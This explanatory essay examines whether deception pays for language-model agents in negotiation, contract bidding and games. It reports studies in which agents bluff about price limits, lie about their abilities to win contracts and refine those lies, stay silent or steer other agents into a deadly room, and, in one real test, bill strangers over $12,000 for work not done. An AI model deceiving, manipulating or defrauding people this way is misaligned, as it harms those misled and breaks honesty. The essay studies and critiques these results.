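Honesty increases earnings only if it makes cooperation possible. In another of the games that Shi and colleagues used, each player starts a round with five tokens and can put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each player earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. By then Claude's agents were contributing about two tokens each and earning 6.07, while GPT-5.2's agents were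 contributing almost nothing, as they had usually announced, and earning 5.03.

Diplomacy gives players incentives both to keep promises and to break them. When two allies need each other's support to take a center, each loses by failing to do its part, as in the Weakest Link. Once one of them can take the other's centers, the position is closer to the Diner's Dilemma, and a promise is worth breaking if the victim believes it and has too little time or strength left to respond.

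## What language models gain by misstating facts in bargaining

An agent can also deceive without breaking a promise, by misstating what it has, wants or knows. Such lies are often harder to catch, because no later move contradicts them. If a buyer falsely claims that it can't pay more than $1,000, the seller may never find out.

Programs misstated facts in bargaining before today's language models existed. In 2017 researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained bots to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner, when neither side knew how much the other valued each item. Park and colleagues recount in *AI Deception* that the bots pretended to want items they had no use for, so that they could later appear to compromise by giving them up. For example, a bot that wants only the hats can demand the ball too, then concede it in return for the last hat. The researchers had not programmed this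 tactic, which the bots discovered while learning to get better deals.

### Bluffing about a limit

When two sides haggle over a price, the most useful fact to misstate is usually one's own limit, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, describe the sale of a used laptop. The seller will take $900 or more, the buyer will pay up to $1,200, and neither knows the other's limit. The seller asks for $1,400 and the buyer offers $950. The seller falsely replies "I can't go that low" and asks for $1,150. The buyer then offers $1,050, the seller accepts, and each side is $150 better off than with no deal.

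This bluff was cheap because the seller could still back down. A seller that sticks to a false limit may lose the sale. Suppose the seller names a limit and never goes below it. The buyer's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $900 to $1,200, and the buyer states it honestly. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's claim, they split the difference, and otherwise there is no deal. If the seller overstates its limit by *x* dollars, and the buyer's limit is *y* dollars above $900, the seller's average gain is

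(1/300) × ∫ (*x* + *y*)/2 d*y*, from *y* = *x* to *y* = 300

which equals 75 + *x*/2 − *x*²/400.

| Limit the seller claims | Chance of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 (the truth) | 100% | $75 | $75 |
| $1,000 | 67% | $100 | $33 |
| $1,100 | 33% | $75 | $8 |
| $1,200 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

A moderate bluff raises the seller's average gain by a third, even though it loses a third of the deals. If the seller doubles the bluff, it gains no more than it would by telling the truth. Every bluff lowers the two sides' combined gain, and even more deals will fail if the buyer also understates its limit.

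Changing the rules of bargaining can't fully solve this problem. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about trades in which both sides keep their limits private. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, no system can make honesty each side's best policy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, run without a subsidy and still complete every deal that would benefit both sides.

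### Hard bargaining without a false statement

A high opening price can have much the same effect as a bluff. Asking $1,400 for the laptop suggests that the seller's lowest acceptable price is high, but the seller has said nothing false, so a count of lies would miss this kind of influence.

Yale University promoted its research in December 2026 as giving "some of the clearest answers yet" to which AI system does better when two of them bargain, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). OpenAI's o3 did best in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, which also had 15,000 negotiations. The tournament paired five models from 2025 in every combination of buyer and seller. Each pairing bargained over 600 products for at most ten rounds, and the seller named the first price. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the products.

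The table covers those 400. A model's share is how much of the gap between the two limits it captured when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals made as buyer | Share as seller | Deals made as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

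As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, the lowest price it could accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then closed an average of 55 percent of the remaining gap between its asking price and its limit in each round, more than any other seller. With a limit of $900, a seller following these averages would ask for about $2,740, then $1,730, then $1,270. o3 could therefore make an extreme demand and still reach an acceptable price within a few rounds. It captured 88 percent of the available gains when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, but 68 percent when selling to another copy of itself.

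Gemini 2.5 Pro was slower to lower its price. It also captured a large share, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than o3, as expected from the laptop calculation for a seller that holds firm on price.

These results don't establish that o3 won by lying. Bergemann and colleagues measured offers and concessions, not how often a model misstated its limit. They also gave every model the same advice, which included aggressive opening offers and pressure tactics, so o3's advantage came from how well it used that advice. The tournament does show that an agent can get most of the benefit of a bluff without losing the sale if it backs down when necessary.

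A negotiator that refuses to concede can lose more from failed deals than it gains from better terms. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's bargaining, which made both hold out for better terms. Before training, the larger one, selling to GPT-4.1, made deals in 97 percent of its negotiations and captured 39 percent of the gains in those deals, or about 38 percent overall. After training, it made deals in only 49 percent. The trained sellers captured at most 68 percent of the gains in their completed deals at any price level, so the larger model's overall share can't have been above about 33 percent. The smaller model lost fewer deals, and its overall share rose from roughly 25 to 41 percent.

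Pressure can also extract money that honest bargaining would not. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell in 11.5 percent of these cases, nearly always at a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent, and o3 never did when selling to another instance of itself.

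Aggression was riskier in a larger competition at MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that warm agents consistently did better. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal. A warm agent can still be dishonest, though, for example by misstating its limit.

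### Lying about abilities to win a contract

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured lies directly in *Evolving Deception*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract, such as a technology consulting job. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, limitations, costs and delivery times. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compares each bidder's statements with its profile.

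The researchers used the auditor's findings to calculate three measures:

- The deception rate is the share of sessions in which a bidder says at least one false thing.
- Deception intensity is the average number of separate false claims per session.
- Deception density is the share of a bidder's turns that contain deception.

Suppose a bidder takes four turns in each of two sessions. It makes no false claims in one session and three in the other, spread over two turns. Its deception rate is 50 percent, its intensity is 1.5 and its density is 25 percent. The density figures for contests with a single proposal are harder to interpret. With only one turn per session, density should equal the deception rate, but the published densities are much lower.

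Six models took part: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They lied in most sessions, whether their instructions permitted deception or did not mention it. In contests with one proposal per bidder, permission raised the average deception rate from 88 to 94 percent and the average density from 48 to 67 percent. Win rates rose only from 5.7 to 6.7 percent, a difference of three wins in 300 contests (50 per model).

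Two equal bidders would each win half the time, and the most likely explanation for win rates this low is that the tested agent had the weaker profile. The paper's opening illustration shows an agent that wins no bids at first because of its limited abilities. If so, a client that knew the truth would usually prefer the other bidder, and the game tests whether an unsuitable bidder can win a contract by lying. The results give little evidence about whether a capable bidder would gain by exaggerating.

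In longer contests, where bidders could question each other's claims, permission to lie raised the average number of false claims from 3.2 to 4.2 per session. The reported win rate fell in six of the seven model pairings and stayed the same in the other. Ying and colleagues conclude that restrained lying works better than constant fabrication. That may be true, but both bidders apparently had the same permission, so the comparison can't show whether a bidder does better by lying more than its rival.

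### What bidders learned from a past round

The results changed once agents could learn. After one bidding session, an agent reviewed what it and its rival had said and how the session had gone, then rewrote its own instructions without any change to the underlying model. This table averages the results for all six models.

| Instructions and experience | Contests won | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session | Deception density |
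|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception not mentioned, before learning | 6% | 88% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Deception permitted, before learning | 7% | 94% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Deception not mentioned, after learning | 37% | 94% | 3.7 | 63% |
| Deception permitted, after learning | 41% | 95% | 3.8 | 76% |

Win rates and the amount of deception both rose, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by improving their lies. But the middle rows of the table make it hard to attribute the higher win rates to the amount of lying. Inexperienced agents with permission lied about as much as experienced agents without it, yet they won only 7 percent of their contests, compared with 37 percent for the experienced agents. Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent when it had permission, while its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session.

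The agents must have learned something else, perhaps which lies the client believed. For example, if a rival had promised delivery in six weeks, an agent could claim four the next time instead of inventing an unrelated qualification. The agents may also have learned to answer the client's request more directly, which an honest bidder could do too.

To separate these effects, the researchers told some agents to look for truthful strategies when revising their instructions and told others to look for misleading ones. Gemini won every contest after the honest guidance, and Kimi won 90 percent after the deceptive guidance. But even after the honest guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had no guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the high figure as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define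 it as a count of falsehoods. Either the guidance failed to make these agents honest or the auditor was counting something other than lies. The experiment therefore has no clearly honest bidder to compare with the deceptive ones, and Gemini's wins are not strong evidence that honesty can win.

The paper also argues that deception transfers better to new situations. Agents learned a strategy in one scenario and used it in nine others. Without learning, they won between 11 and 22 percent of these contests. After deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while Qwen won 67 percent after honest guidance. If each model played each new scenario once, Qwen's scores were nine and six wins out of nine, a gap that could easily be chance. Honest guidance also seems to have produced most of Qwen's improvement.

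Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, this means that once everybody has adopted the strategy, a few players using a different one can't displace it. Testing this would require a population of agents that compete over many generations, but in this experiment each agent revised its instructions once. The client also had no chance to learn, because the winner never had to do the work. In a real market, a client that hired a consultant because of invented experience would probably find out, refuse to pay and warn others.

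The study has better evidence that the agents lied knowingly than that lying helped them. In their private reflections, unguided Gemini agents explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns and unguided Qwen agents in 60 percent. When asked to judge their own statements, unguided agents identified every statement the auditor marked as false. After deceptive guidance, Gemini identified only 67 percent and Qwen 70 percent. Some agents justified their false claims as strategically necessary, so a model's own account of its honesty may become less reliable as it gets better at deceiving.

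A Reuters report from September 2026 almost certainly describes the same experiment, since it names the same four institutions and dates the experiment to March. The report, published by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), describes agents that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender and "doubled down" when told to try again. It attributes the lies to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the makers of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. But without permission to deceive, the American models in the study lied in 90 percent of one-proposal sessions on average, compared with 87 percent for the Chinese models.

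### Keeping quiet about a danger

A bidder in Ying and colleagues' game lies about itself. In *Four Bridges*, one agent knows which of four rooms is deadly and decides whether to warn three others. The other rooms hold food. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. Two agents in the same food room score 1 point each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the deadly room loses 1 point.

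Under these rules the informed agent can gain by staying silent. If one of the others enters the deadly room and the remaining three agents each take a food room, the informed agent scores 2 and the group scores 5. If everyone knows about the danger, four agents have to fit into three food rooms, so two must share. The group can then score 6, but the average per agent is 1.5. An honest agent can still get 2 if it claims a room before the others do.

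When eight frontier models played each other, deceiving the others gave the informed agent almost no advantage. It had a food room to itself in 91 percent of runs, and this varied little between honest and deceptive behavior. Honest informed agents may have done about as well as deceptive ones because many agents didn't trust the warnings. Of the 237 agents that were warned by an honest informed agent, those that openly doubted the warning entered the deadly room 44 percent of the time, and the rest 21 percent. Their doubts were understandable, because an agent that wants a food room to itself has a reason to tell the others that the room is deadly.

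A more honest model did worse when the other players listened to it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used two methods to make one model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest, and had it play three copies of Google's Gemma 4. Steering shifts the model's internal activity toward a pattern associated with honest answers, while CATCH trains it further to give honest answers.

| Version of the informed agent | Deceptive runs | Runs in which another agent entered the deadly room | Runs in which the informed agent had a food room to itself |
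|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, weakest | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, second level | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, third level | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strongest | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

The unmodified agent must have averaged at least 1.4 points (0.80 × 2 − 0.20 × 1), while the most strongly steered one averaged at most 1.27 (0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 1). The honest agent saved the others but scored lower itself. Part of the lower score may have come from slower responses, because the Gemma agents responded faster and could claim a room before the informed agent did. *Four Bridges* also does not establish whether the changes made the model a weaker player.

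The other agents were also more likely to voice doubt when a warning was short. Only 4 percent did so after the longer warnings that the strongest steering produced, compared with 37 percent after CATCH's short ones. This may explain why some agents still died when the CATCH model played, even though it named the deadly room in 94 percent of its runs.

The paper defines deception broadly enough to include staying silent while another agent walks into danger, which Grok 4.6 did in most of its runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually went further and proposed the deadly room to another agent. But the pipeline classified the informed agent as making a false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 standard runs. These models mostly had no need to lie, because the other agents didn't know there was anything to ask about.

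The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. The prospect of questions made six of the eight models much more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90 percent to zero, and Claude Opus 5's from 100 to 18 percent. The other agents believed honest warnings, and an agent entered the deadly room in only one of 229 honest runs. But the prospect of questions also led some models that had previously kept quiet to lie outright. The number of runs classified as false statements rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied knowing which room was deadly.

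Higher stakes had much less effect. When the researchers told the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100 to 76 percent. This may be partly because all agents were instructed to maximize their scores and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret. A model that treats the scenario as only a game may give less weight to a fictional death than to a real one.

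### Invoices for work that nobody did

Agents have also made false claims to real people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then used the payment service Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

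The seven agents earned nothing and together cost the company nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. This is weak evidence that lying is unprofitable, because Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, before recipients had much chance to pay them. The lie was also unusually easy to detect, because people generally know whether they have hired somebody, whereas a seller seldom learns how much a buyer was willing to pay.
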